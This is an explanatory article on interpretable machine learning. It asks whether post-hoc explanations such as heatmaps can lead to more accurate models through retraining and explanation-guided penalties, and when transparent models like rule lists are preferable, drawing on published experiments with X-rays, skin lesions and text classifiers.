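# Can post-hoc explanation make a model more accurate, and when is a transparent model preferable?

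## What are transparent models and post-hoc explanations, and what is claimed for each?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how to find out what a predictive model has learned. A predictive model takes in the features of a case, such as a patient's age or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the labels (known answers) of past cases. If a model has only a handful of parameters, a person can read them and see why it made a prediction. A neural network may have millions, and reading them explains little.

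Developers can build a transparent model, whose form lets its intended audience read how it reaches a prediction. Such models are also called "inherently interpretable", and the approach "model-based interpretability". Alternatively, developers can train a black-box model, whose parameters do not show people how it reaches a prediction, and add a post-hoc explanation, which is information about what the model has learned, extracted after training without changing the model. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, proposed a vocabulary for choosing between these approaches. They also claimed that explanations might help raise a model's accuracy, that a transparent model is preferable wherever it is accurate enough, and that combining the two approaches is sometimes ideal.

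### A rule list and a heatmap

A model can be small enough to print in full. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, fitted a rule list to the passenger records of the Titanic, and this is all of it:

- For an adult man, the chance of survival is 21%.
- Failing that, for anyone in third class, it is 44%.
- Failing that, for anyone in first class, it is 96%.
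- For everybody else it is 88%.

The reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits. For a girl in third class, that is the second line, which predicts 44%. A man in first class fits the first line, which predicts 21%, so his class doesn't affect the prediction. The list is both the model and the reason for each prediction, so nobody needs a separate explanation.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to recognise which of three American hospital systems a chest X-ray came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 new images from one of them, the National Institutes of Health. The type of network they used has 6,963,081 parameters. To see what the network relied on, they divided each image into a grid of 49 regions, computed how much each region raised the score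 for one hospital system over the others, and coloured the image accordingly. On some of these heatmaps, the bright spot was over a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner when they take the X-ray. An attribution is a score for how much an input feature contributed to a prediction, and a heatmap (or saliency map) is a set of attributions laid over an image.

The heatmap is computed from the network but is separate from it, and can leave things out. Zech and colleagues had scaled theirs to show only the most influential regions. When they examined the regions individually, on average about 36 of the 49 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. The network therefore did not need the token, although someone who trusted the heatmap might have covered it and expected the network to fail.

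Other post-hoc explanations consist of a sentence of text or a set of similar past cases. Researchers also use distillation, in which they train a second, usually simpler model to reproduce what the first has learned.

### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy

Murdoch and colleagues point out that a model may approximate the world poorly, and an explanation may approximate the model poorly. Predictive accuracy is how well a model predicts cases it was not trained on. Descriptive accuracy, which experimental papers call fidelity or faithfulness, is how well an explanation captures the relationships the model has learned. Even a perfectly faithful explanation is misleading about the patients if the model is bad.

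They also judge an explanation by its relevancy, meaning whether it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient and an engineer who suspects racial discrimination in an image classifier need different information from the same method.

Of the three, predictive accuracy is easy to measure, but descriptive accuracy is hard because we usually don't know what a black box has learned and so can't check an explanation against it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model that imitates the original near that case. They ran it on classifiers that they had restricted to ten features per case, so that they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Those classifiers were already readable, so the result may not carry over to a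 large network. Murdoch and colleagues cite work in which many popular attribution methods gave similar pictures for a trained network and for one with random parameters.

An explanation can also persuade without being faithful. Its plausibility is how well it agrees with a human rationale, which is a person's marking of the parts of the input that should decide the answer. Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy their audience may, knowingly or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

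Murdoch and colleagues see a "common conflict" between predictive and descriptive accuracy. Simple models have consistently high descriptive accuracy but sometimes predict less well on complex data. Complicated models predict well on data such as images, but people struggle to describe what they have learned. In the preprint of their article, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), Murdoch and colleagues wrote that practitioners face this trade-off "often"; in the published version they wrote "sometimes". The conflict doesn't always arise, because when only a few signals matter, a model restricted to a few can be easier to read and also predict better. How much accuracy is lost in practice by using a transparent model has to be measured, and the framework contains no figure for it.

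Which side of the trade-off deserves priority depends on the purpose. For an audit of fairness, descriptive accuracy can matter more.

### Sparsity, simulatability and modularity

A model is sparse if few of its parameters differ from zero. In a sparse linear model, each nonzero parameter belongs to one feature, and its sign and size show which way and how strongly that feature moves the prediction. Murdoch and colleagues say nobody should interpret these parameters if small changes to the data alter their signs or sizes.

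Simulatability, the strictest of their forms of transparency, requires that a person be able to run the whole decision process in their head for any input. The Titanic list meets this standard, as does Murdoch and colleagues' own example, a list of seven if-then statements that predicts stroke within a year in patients with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart rhythm. Letham and colleagues derived that list from the records of 12,586 patients with the condition. Murdoch and colleagues caution that such rules can change a good deal when developers retrain the model. Letham and colleagues were more hopeful because the five lists they obtained from different portions of the data overlapped substantially.

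Models become less simulatable as they grow. A person can follow a short decision tree but can't keep one with thousands of branches in mind. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently transparent, since an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes a model's size from the work needed to use it, since even in a very large tree, the path from the top to any single prediction may be short enough to follow.

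A modular model has parts that people can interpret independently. The standard case is the generalised additive model, which Murdoch and colleagues write, with pairwise terms, as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the chance of death, g is a fixed rescaling, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a two-dimensional map for a pair of features. The model adds these terms together, so a doctor can inspect the curve for age without thinking about blood pressure. Researchers who fitted such a model to 14,199 pneumonia patients found that its asthma term lowered the predicted risk of death. Asthmatics are at higher risk, but many survived because the hospitals had treated them aggressively. Because the asthma term was separate from the others, the researchers could see the error and correct it.

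### What Murdoch and colleagues claimed

The claims stand in the section of the article on future work, and they differ in strength.

Murdoch and colleagues list, among the field's most important open questions, how post-hoc explanations can be used to increase predictive accuracy. In their preprint, they called improving accuracy "one of the most promising potential uses" of post-hoc explanation. In the published version, they describe it more cautiously as a possible "exciting avenue" and note that research on it has been limited, particularly for modern deep learning.

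Elsewhere in the same article, they say that a model's predictive accuracy is already fixed by the time anyone explains it. This is consistent with the idea that explanation can help improve accuracy, because an explanation can show a practitioner that the model has learned something false, and the practitioner can then change the data, the features or the model and train again. One way to do this is explanation-guided training, which uses rationales or attributions as well as labels. Any gain comes from the retraining and the knowledge the practitioner brings to it.

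Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice its fault. It was meant to tell huskies from wolves but looked for snow, because every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood on snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is fair evidence, though from a small sample, that explanations help people find a fault. Nobody repaired the classifier in this experiment, so it does not show whether accuracy would have risen.

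The claim about transparent models is an assertion with conditions. Whenever a transparent model can achieve reasonable predictive accuracy and relevancy, Murdoch and colleagues hold, it is preferable to a more complex model with post-hoc explanation, because of its high descriptive accuracy. It need not equal the black box, only be good enough. They do not say what counts as reasonable, and a great deal hangs on that word: a hospital and an advertiser could accept the principle and draw the line in very different places. (Cynthia Rudin, who worked on the Titanic list, goes further and argues against explaining black boxes at all where the stakes are high.)

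They therefore propose working to make transparent models more accurate. If such models are preferable wherever they are accurate enough, each gain in accuracy makes them an option for more problems. They name better modelling methods and better features as two ways to achieve these gains. As an example of better features, they describe a model of arctic cloud cover in which three well-chosen measurements allowed a simple classifier to predict accurately.

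The claim that combining the approaches is sometimes ideal is made in a single sentence, with no argument, example or condition. Combining them could mean explaining a transparent model that has grown too large to read, distilling a black box into something readable, or using the approaches for different parts of one system.

### Two kinds of test set

Whether an intervention has raised accuracy depends on which cases researchers use to measure it. According to Lipton, they usually split one dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The test cases are new to the model but come from the same source as the training data and have the same quirks.

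*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. A network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position, which happens to match the category in this collection. A standard network learned to use position. That rule scores as well as using shape on a random split, but it fails when the shapes are moved.

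The remedy is to test the model on data from the place where it will be used. Medical researchers call a test set internal if it contains new cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and external if its cases come from elsewhere. The corresponding terms in machine learning are "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

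Zech and colleagues measured the effect of such a shift by training a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then testing it on images from Indiana. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every patient with pneumonia is ranked above every patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on the internal test set and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the internal test set.

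They then varied that imbalance. When both hospital systems had the same share of pneumonia cases, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score was 0.641. The fall in Indiana is uncertain, because the data there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. The internal rise is clear, but it came with no improvement in Indiana.

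Models can even rank in opposite orders on the two test sets. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin compared two classifiers that label texts as Christian or atheist. One was trained on a collection of unedited newsgroup posts, whose headers and names gave away the answer. The other was trained on the same collection after many of those clues had been removed by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on newly collected web pages |
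|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Cleaning the data lowered performance by 5.4 points on the internal test and raised it by 11.7 points on the external one. Whether removing a shortcut improves a model therefore depends on which test is used.

The gap does not always appear. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with realistic shifts, such as between hospitals or wildlife cameras. Models trained in the standard way did worse out of distribution on all ten, but the researchers had selected the datasets for showing such a drop, and they list others where a shift did no appreciable harm. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, a more recent study of gastric cancer, neither of two models performed significantly differently on internal and external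 slides.

A test set from another hospital also may not represent the place where a model will be used. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. That cue would work in many hospitals but fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk has a similar weakness. Its prediction was correct for patients who received aggressive care, but Lipton observes that if a hospital used the prediction to decide who gets that care, it would become false.

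## How can explaining a finished model make it more accurate?

Murdoch and colleagues write that a model's accuracy "is fixed" by the time anyone explains it, so any gain has to come from what people do after reading the explanation. Their account of a data project allows for this, because practitioners update the problem, the data or the model and work through the stages again if the analysis doesn't answer their question.

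### Train, explain, change, retrain

This makes a loop. Developers train a model, explain it, change something in response and train again. What comes out is a second model, and it is this one that may be more accurate. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, complained that most explanation methods for neural networks cover only half of the loop, because they give practitioners insight into a model and no way to act on it. (Singh, Murdoch and Yu worked on both this paper and the 2019 article.)

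In the interactive form of the loop, a person looks at explanations of individual predictions and corrects them. The predictions can be chosen by hand, at random, or by a rule such as how certain the model is, according to *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, considered this process too slow and automated much of it. Their software groups the heatmaps of many images and picks out unusual clusters, or collects the image regions that matter most to a given internal feature of the network. Developers search the results for artifacts, which are things in the image unrelated to the diagnosis. The software then locates each artifact in other images, and the developers correct the network, test it and start again.

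They found networks that relied on band-aids, rulers and marks drawn on the skin in photographs of skin lesions, and corrected one network for all three in turn. A network trained to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands had learned to use the letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand to mark the side. Because the dataset shows all hands at a similar size, the letter looks bigger next to a small child's hand. Only one of the two search methods found this shortcut.

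Developers have several things they can change once they have found a fault. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes a range from updating a model's parameters directly to retraining it with extra terms in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph, they could change:

- the loss, by adding a penalty that grows with the attribution on snow;
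- the data, by collecting photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow;
- the features, by cutting out the background before training;
- the weights (the network's parameters), by adjusting those that respond to snow;
- the model class, by switching to a type of model that cannot use the background.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had people who knew no machine learning choose which features to remove from a model. They showed crowd workers explanations of predictions by the newsgroup classifier that had scored 57.3% on web pages about religion, and asked which words it should not use. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each post. The researchers deleted the words each worker had marked, retrained the classifier once per worker, and showed each new version to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Average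 accuracy on the web pages rose, and each chain of three workers spent just under 11 minutes in total.

If there are several finished models to choose from, explanations can help a user pick the more accurate one without any retraining. In a simulation, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built pairs of random forests (collections of decision trees) whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on validation data but by at least 5% on test data. The validation scores were therefore too close to show which forest was better. The gap on test data came from ten artificial features that correlated with the label only in the training and validation data. A simulated user who distrusted those features picked the better forest more reliably with LIME's explanations than with those of rival methods.

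*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) covers methods that work with recognisable properties such as stripes or band-aids. It found that most of the literature aims to make models easier to interpret, and that fewer papers aim to improve predictions on new data.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Suppose D is the training data with its labels, f is the model that training produces from D, and E is an explanation derived from f and D. Anyone who has D could, with enough computing power, work out f and E for themselves. So for a new case x with an unknown label y,

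P(y | x, D, E) = P(y | x, D)

A reasoner who has already drawn every possible conclusion from D learns nothing more about the label from the explanation. The random numbers used in training carry no information about wolves. If f began as a network trained on other pictures, those pictures must also count as part of D.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved a theorem of this kind for people who make decisions with a model's help. Let X be the features of a case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z an explanation computed from the two. If R is the best average score an ideal reasoner could reach with the information in brackets, then

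R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Processing information cannot add to it. The theorem applies this principle to decisions on single cases, but the principle also holds for retraining. Guo and colleagues point out that people are not ideal reasoners, and that an explanation may help them extract information the features already contain.

A more accurate second model therefore needs knowledge from people, new data, or better use of the existing data.

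The crowd workers didn't know the web pages existed, but they supplied knowledge by telling words about religion from the names of frequent posters. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, in which 70 healthcare professionals edited the training data of a random forest. Some saw statistics about the data and its quality problems, some saw which features and rules the model relied on, and some saw both. After retraining, the models were significantly more accurate when the people who edited their data had seen both kinds of explanation than when they had seen only one. The experiment compared only kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how well the professionals would have done without any.

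With fresh data, the explanation only shows developers what to collect. The new information is in the labels of the new pictures.

A model can make better use of the same data because no training procedure is an ideal reasoner. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined a measure of how much information an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike the classical measure of information, it can increase through computation alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related argument about what such observers can learn from data that someone has merely transformed. These papers suggest that a gain in accuracy without new information would not be paradoxical, though neither is about explanations.

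We can test this reasoning by looking at methods that run the loop without a person. *Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) introduces one. One network, the learner, classifies images, and software produces heatmaps of its predictions. The researchers train a second network, the critic, to identify an image's class from the heatmap alone. They then train the learner further, both to classify images correctly and to yield heatmaps from which the critic can do the same. In a variant for models that work with named properties, such as the colour of a bird's wing, the critic ranks logical statements instead.

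| Test | Ordinary training | With self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Chest X-rays (ChestMNIST) | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Scenes of simple objects (CLEVR-Hans3) | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Birds (CUB-10) | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Digits with a shortcut placed apart from the digit | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| Digits with colour as the shortcut | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| The same, with some shortcut-free examples available | 87.2% | 46.0% |

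Accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 points on the four ordinary tests, though it fell on one of them. The content of the critic's feedback seems to matter, but the evidence is weak. With 3,000 training digits, accuracy was 93.8% after ordinary training, 94.3% with the critic and 93.1% with a critic that guessed at random. The real critic's result varied between runs by nearly as much as its gain over ordinary training.

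The shortcut tests are more informative. In the first, every training picture contained the shortcut, so nothing in the data marked that cue as false, yet accuracy on pictures without it rose by 15 points. Both the digit's shape and the misleading cue predicted the label in training, and the procedure happened to favour shape. It did not do so when the shortcut was colour. A heatmap highlights a digit's pixels whether the network is using their colour or their arrangement, so the critic's feedback could not separate the two. Even when the researchers gave the critic shortcut-free examples, accuracy was 41 points lower than when they simply added those examples to the training data.

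So a gain doesn't always need a person in the loop. But a person still has to choose heatmaps as the type of explanation, and that choice assumes that position separates good evidence from bad. The assumption holds in only one of the two shortcut tests. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the fit between the type of explanation and the type of shortcut explains much of the difference between the tests.

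### The snow classifier in numbers

In the husky experiment, the students first saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier was wrong only about a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Murdoch and colleagues used this case to ask whether a practitioner could make such a model predict better by correcting what it has learned. Some invented figures show what the answer depends on.

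Suppose half of all pictures show wolves and half show huskies. In the training pictures, snow appears behind 90% of the wolves and 10% of the huskies. A classifier that uses only snow is right 90% of the time on similar pictures, but only half of the time where snow is equally common behind both animals. A second classifier, which uses only the animal's shape, is right 85% of the time in both settings.

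Replacing the snow classifier with the shape classifier costs 5 points on the first kind of picture and gains 35 on the second. If a share p of the pictures people will actually submit is of the second kind, the overall accuracies are

snow: 0.90 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p = 0.90 − 0.40p

shape: 0.85

The two are equal at p = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125, so the correction pays once more than 12.5% of real cases come from the place where snow is uninformative. In general, if a correction costs c points in the familiar setting and gains g in the other, it pays when

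p > c / (c + g)

The same calculation applies to real experiments. Cleaning the newsgroup data lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on held-out posts and raised it by 11.7 on web pages, so it raises overall accuracy if web pages make up more than about 32% of the texts. Pahde and colleagues stamped a piece of text onto some training pictures of one type of skin lesion, trained a common network, ResNet-18, and then corrected it by penalising attributions on the text. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.8% on the original test pictures and rose from 35.6% to 75.7% on test pictures that all carried the text. That correction raises overall accuracy once more than about one picture in ten has the text on it for no medical reason.

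The heatmap does not give the value of p. The training pictures do not show that snow is a bad cue, either. Snow is the better of the two cues in that collection, and an ideal reasoner with no other information would keep it. The objection to snow comes from someone who knows that huskies also go out in it. If developers can tell which setting a picture comes from, they may do better to keep both classifiers and use each where it is more accurate.

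### What has to go right

The example assumes that the heatmap is correct about the snow. If the classifier actually relied on a kennel fence, removing the snow wouldn't fix the fault and might discard useful information. Rieger and colleagues state that their approach assumes a truthful explanation method. An explanation can also be true but too coarse, as with the coloured digits, where it correctly showed that the digit's pixels mattered.

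A false explanation may still lead to a repair that works by luck, so a gain in accuracy does not prove that the explanation was true. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 points, and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Crediting an improvement to an explanation's content requires this kind of comparison with a random explanation.

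The person's correction must also be right. Rieger and colleagues warn that if the target explanations are wrong or biased, the model will become wrong and biased too. This was easy for the crowd workers: of the 200 or so words that each chain deleted on average, 174 had been picked by at least half of the workers. It is harder in medicine. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) applied a newer version of the same cycle to skin photographs, images of the gut, chest X-rays and heart recordings. The software finds suspicious patterns and much of the data that contains them, but people still have to decide which patterns are faults, ideally developers and medical experts together. For instance, the marks that dermatologists draw on skin have no causal effect on the diagnosis, but they can have a medical meaning. A network may also entangle the colours of a dangerous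 lesion with ordinary variation in skin tone, so that suppressing its representation of one could damage its representation of the other.

Even a sound correction improves accuracy little if the fault rarely matters in the cases the model is used on. In the 2023 experiments, the ResNet-18 network also relied on band-aids, a fault that anyone looking at the heatmap would have wanted to fix. One correction raised its accuracy on pictures with a band-aid pasted in from 76.8% to 77.5% but lowered it on the original pictures from 83.3% to 81.5%. By the formula above, this correction would raise overall accuracy only if more than 72% of real pictures had a misleading band-aid in them. The comparison is rough because the pasted band-aids may cover part of the lesion.

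The repair also has to change what the model does, not just its heatmaps. Here are four attempts by Pahde and colleagues to stop networks from relying on the stamped text.

| Network and repair | Share of attribution on the text | Accuracy with the text on every picture | Accuracy on original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, penalty on gradients | 37.6% → 16.9% | 35.6% → 75.7% | 89.5% → 84.8% |
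| VGG-16, penalty on gradients | 76.3% → 12.0% | 19.1% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 85.4% |
| VGG-16, penalty on another kind of attribution | 76.3% → 78.4% | 19.1% → 18.9% | 86.9% → 86.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, retraining with a trace of the text added to its internal activations | 63.9% → 65.6% | 30.2% → 79.4% | 90.8% → 87.3% |

Heatmaps would make the network in the second row look largely repaired, but it still got two thirds of the stamped pictures wrong. In the last row, the attributions hardly moved, yet accuracy on stamped pictures more than doubled. A developer who checked these repairs by looking at new heatmaps would have approved the wrong network, so the check has to use pictures in which the shortcut is misleading.

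The same penalty worked on one network but barely worked on another, VGG-16. Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2022) reviewed such methods in *Beyond Explaining* and likewise concluded that success varies with the model, the dataset and the explanation method. The penalty probably had little effect on VGG-16 because the researchers who tested the penalty had retrained only the last layer of each network. They think the text was too strong a signal in VGG-16 for that layer alone to learn another way of telling the lesions apart.

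## Does training a model to give the right explanation improve its predictions?

The gradient penalty that repaired ResNet-18 but barely changed VGG-16 is one form of explanation-guided training, in which developers specify what a correct explanation would look like and penalise the network during training when its explanations differ. This can raise accuracy on shifted data. But experiments comparing different uses of a rationale suggest that the rationale helps most when developers use it to change the training images, and much less when they use it to correct the network's explanations.

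### The objective

Rieger and colleagues give the general form. In slightly simpler notation, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

L(f(X), y) + λ · L_E(E(X), E*)

- X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels and f(X) for the network's predictions.
- L is the prediction loss, which grows as the predictions depart from the labels.
- E(X) is the explanation that software computes from the current network, usually a set of attributions.
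- E* is the explanation people want, such as an attribution of zero on every band-aid.
- L_E is the explanation loss, which grows as E(X) departs from E*.
- λ is a number that sets how much the explanation loss counts. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training.

These techniques are the ones people use on finished models, but software recomputes E(X) throughout training, so the explanations are not strictly post-hoc. Training calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The explanation must therefore change smoothly with the parameters, which rules out many methods.

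People supply the rationales, E*, only for the training data, and the trained network predicts without them. Drawing rationales by hand takes a lot of work, so Rieger and colleagues wrote rules to produce them where they could. To find band-aids in photographs of skin, their software divided each picture into regions and selected those whose colour was very different from typical white skin.

### Penalising gradients

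Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the best-known version in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, describe the penalty for a task with two classes. In essence it is

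Σᵢ [ (1 − mᵢ) · ∂(log p₀ + log p₁)/∂xᵢ ]²

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and p₀ and p₁ are the predicted probabilities of the two classes. The mask mᵢ is 1 if people marked the pixel as relevant and 0 if they didn't. Marked pixels drop out of the sum, so the network can depend on them without penalty. The penalty is small if slight changes to the unmarked pixels barely affect the probabilities.

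Minimising a penalty on gradients requires computing gradients of gradients. Rieger and colleagues found that this more than doubles the memory needed, and it often forces developers to train on fewer pictures at a time. The penalty also treats each pixel separately, so it is less effective if the fault lies in how the network combines pixels.

### Splitting the output in two

Rieger and colleagues' own method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), avoids both problems by using a different explanation. Contextual decomposition divides the network's raw scores g(x), from which it calculates its probabilities, into two parts:

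g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

β is the share credited to a chosen group of features, such as the pixels of a band-aid, and γ is everything else. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, set out how to carry this division through the network layer by layer. Where a layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a constant b, the rule is

β → Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

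γ → Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

so each part takes a portion of the constant that matches its size. Most image networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. There the rule is

β → ReLU(β)

γ → ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

Suppose one unit of a network receives 3 from the band-aid and −5 from the rest of the picture, and its constant is 0.8. The constant splits into 0.3 and 0.5, so β is 3.3 and γ is −4.5. Their sum is −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0. The rule then sets β to 3.3 and γ to −3.3. These still add up to the true output, but the band-aid gets a large positive share even though the unit outputs 0. The division between β and γ is partly a convention, and another reasonable convention could give a different explanation of the same network.

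CDEP converts the β of each chosen group to a probability and penalises its distance from the target. A group can contain one pixel or many, so developers can penalise single pixels without penalising larger shapes. The calculation takes about as long as making a prediction. Developers can also retrain only the last layers of a network.

### What CDEP achieved

Rieger and colleagues tested the method on one real medical task and several artificial ones. The medical dataset had photographs of 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant skin lesions. About half of the benign photographs showed a coloured band-aid, and none of the malignant ones did. In ColorMNIST, each handwritten digit has its own colour during training, and the colours are inverted in the test set. In DecoyMNIST, a grey square in a random corner indicates the digit during training. They also added misleading words to film reviews,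 which a network had to classify as positive or negative.

| Test | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, pictures without patches (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| DecoyMNIST | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Reviews with "text" or "video" planted | 56.6% | not tested | 75.4% |
| Reviews with "the" or "a" planted | 57.8% | not tested | 68.2% |
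| Reviews with "he" or "she" planted | 64.2% | not tested | 78.0% |

The skin-cancer result is the closest to practice, and the improvement is small. Rieger and colleagues also trained an ordinary network after dropping every picture with a patch. It scored 0.88, only 0.01 below CDEP, even though it trained without about half of the benign pictures. The difference could come from the additional pictures that CDEP kept. The scores are averages of three runs, with a spread of less than 0.006.

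The comparison is not entirely fair to the gradient penalty, which needed so much memory that the researchers had to train with only 16 pictures at a time and a very low learning rate, and couldn't search widely for better settings. The test also leaves out the most dangerous case, a cancer beside a band-aid. No malignant picture had a patch, so neither the full test set nor the part without patches shows what the network would do in that case.

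On ColorMNIST, random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The ordinary network did far worse because it had learned the colours and the test reversed them. CDEP penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, and accuracy rose to 31.0%. The penalty changed what the network used, and none of the other penalties Rieger and colleagues tried beat chance. But the network still got more than two thirds of the digits wrong, and they point out that converting the pictures to a single colour channel would have solved the problem.

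DecoyMNIST is easier because the square is always in a corner, away from the digit. All the penalties worked there, and the older gradient penalty had the highest average. A shortcut seems much easier to penalise when it is separate from the object than when it is spread over the object.

In another experiment, Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They used CDEP to increase the attribution to race and its interactions with other features, so that the networks would learn how those features differ between groups. The share of Black defendants wrongly marked for imprisonment fell from 47% to 39%. Accuracy was 67.8% with ordinary training, 68.5% with race hidden and 68.8% with CDEP, differences no larger than the spread between runs. The penalty therefore changed how errors were distributed among defendants but did not clearly reduce their number.

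### Chest X-rays with and without a shift

Viviano and colleagues tested the assumption behind this approach, that a network whose heatmaps highlight the right anatomy will also generalise better. They built two tasks from real X-rays and controlled the strength of the shortcut in each.

In one task, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-ray images from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test, 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections differ visibly. In the other task, networks had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The masks were boxes around the signs of disease. For each task, the researchers also made a version without the shortcut.

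They compared ordinary training and the gradient penalty with four other methods:

- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal response to the full picture and its response to a copy with the pixels outside the mask scrambled.
- The adversarial method has the same aim as ActDiff, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two responses apart.
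- As a control, they trained a network in the ordinary way on the scrambled copies alone, with no explanation loss.

These are the average AUCs over ten runs.

| Method | Enlarged heart, shifted | Enlarged heart, no shift | Pneumonia, shifted | Pneumonia, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
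| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Scrambled copies only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Several methods helped under the shift, but without it none raised the AUC by more than 0.01, and some made predictions much worse. The control had the best average on the shifted heart task, although its results varied a lot between runs. On that task at least, a developer with masks could have trained on altered pictures without using explanations.

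The ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.20, well below chance, because it had learned to rely on the direction of the X-rays and the test reversed the link between direction and pneumonia. GradMask raised the AUC to 0.49, which is about chance. It apparently stopped the network from relying on the direction, but the network still couldn't recognise pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues then measured the overlap between each network's heatmaps and the masks, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. On the shifted pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, although the overlap of the gradient heatmaps fell from 0.10 to 0.08. GradMask raised the overlap to 0.17, but the network still predicted no better than chance. Both methods improved overlap and AUC on the heart task. The two measures also rose together in an artificial task, in which networks had to count crosses and ignore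 a box in the corner. Across all the runs on real X-rays, however, the researchers found no strong relation between overlap and AUC.

One reason may be that a shortcut isn't always confined to one part of an image. A scanner can leave traces throughout the image, including inside the mask, and telling the model where to look won't remove them. Viviano and colleagues also caution that their datasets were small and their shifts large. They tuned every method on validation images with the same reversed shortcut as the test images. Most developers don't have such images, and any who did could add them to the training data.

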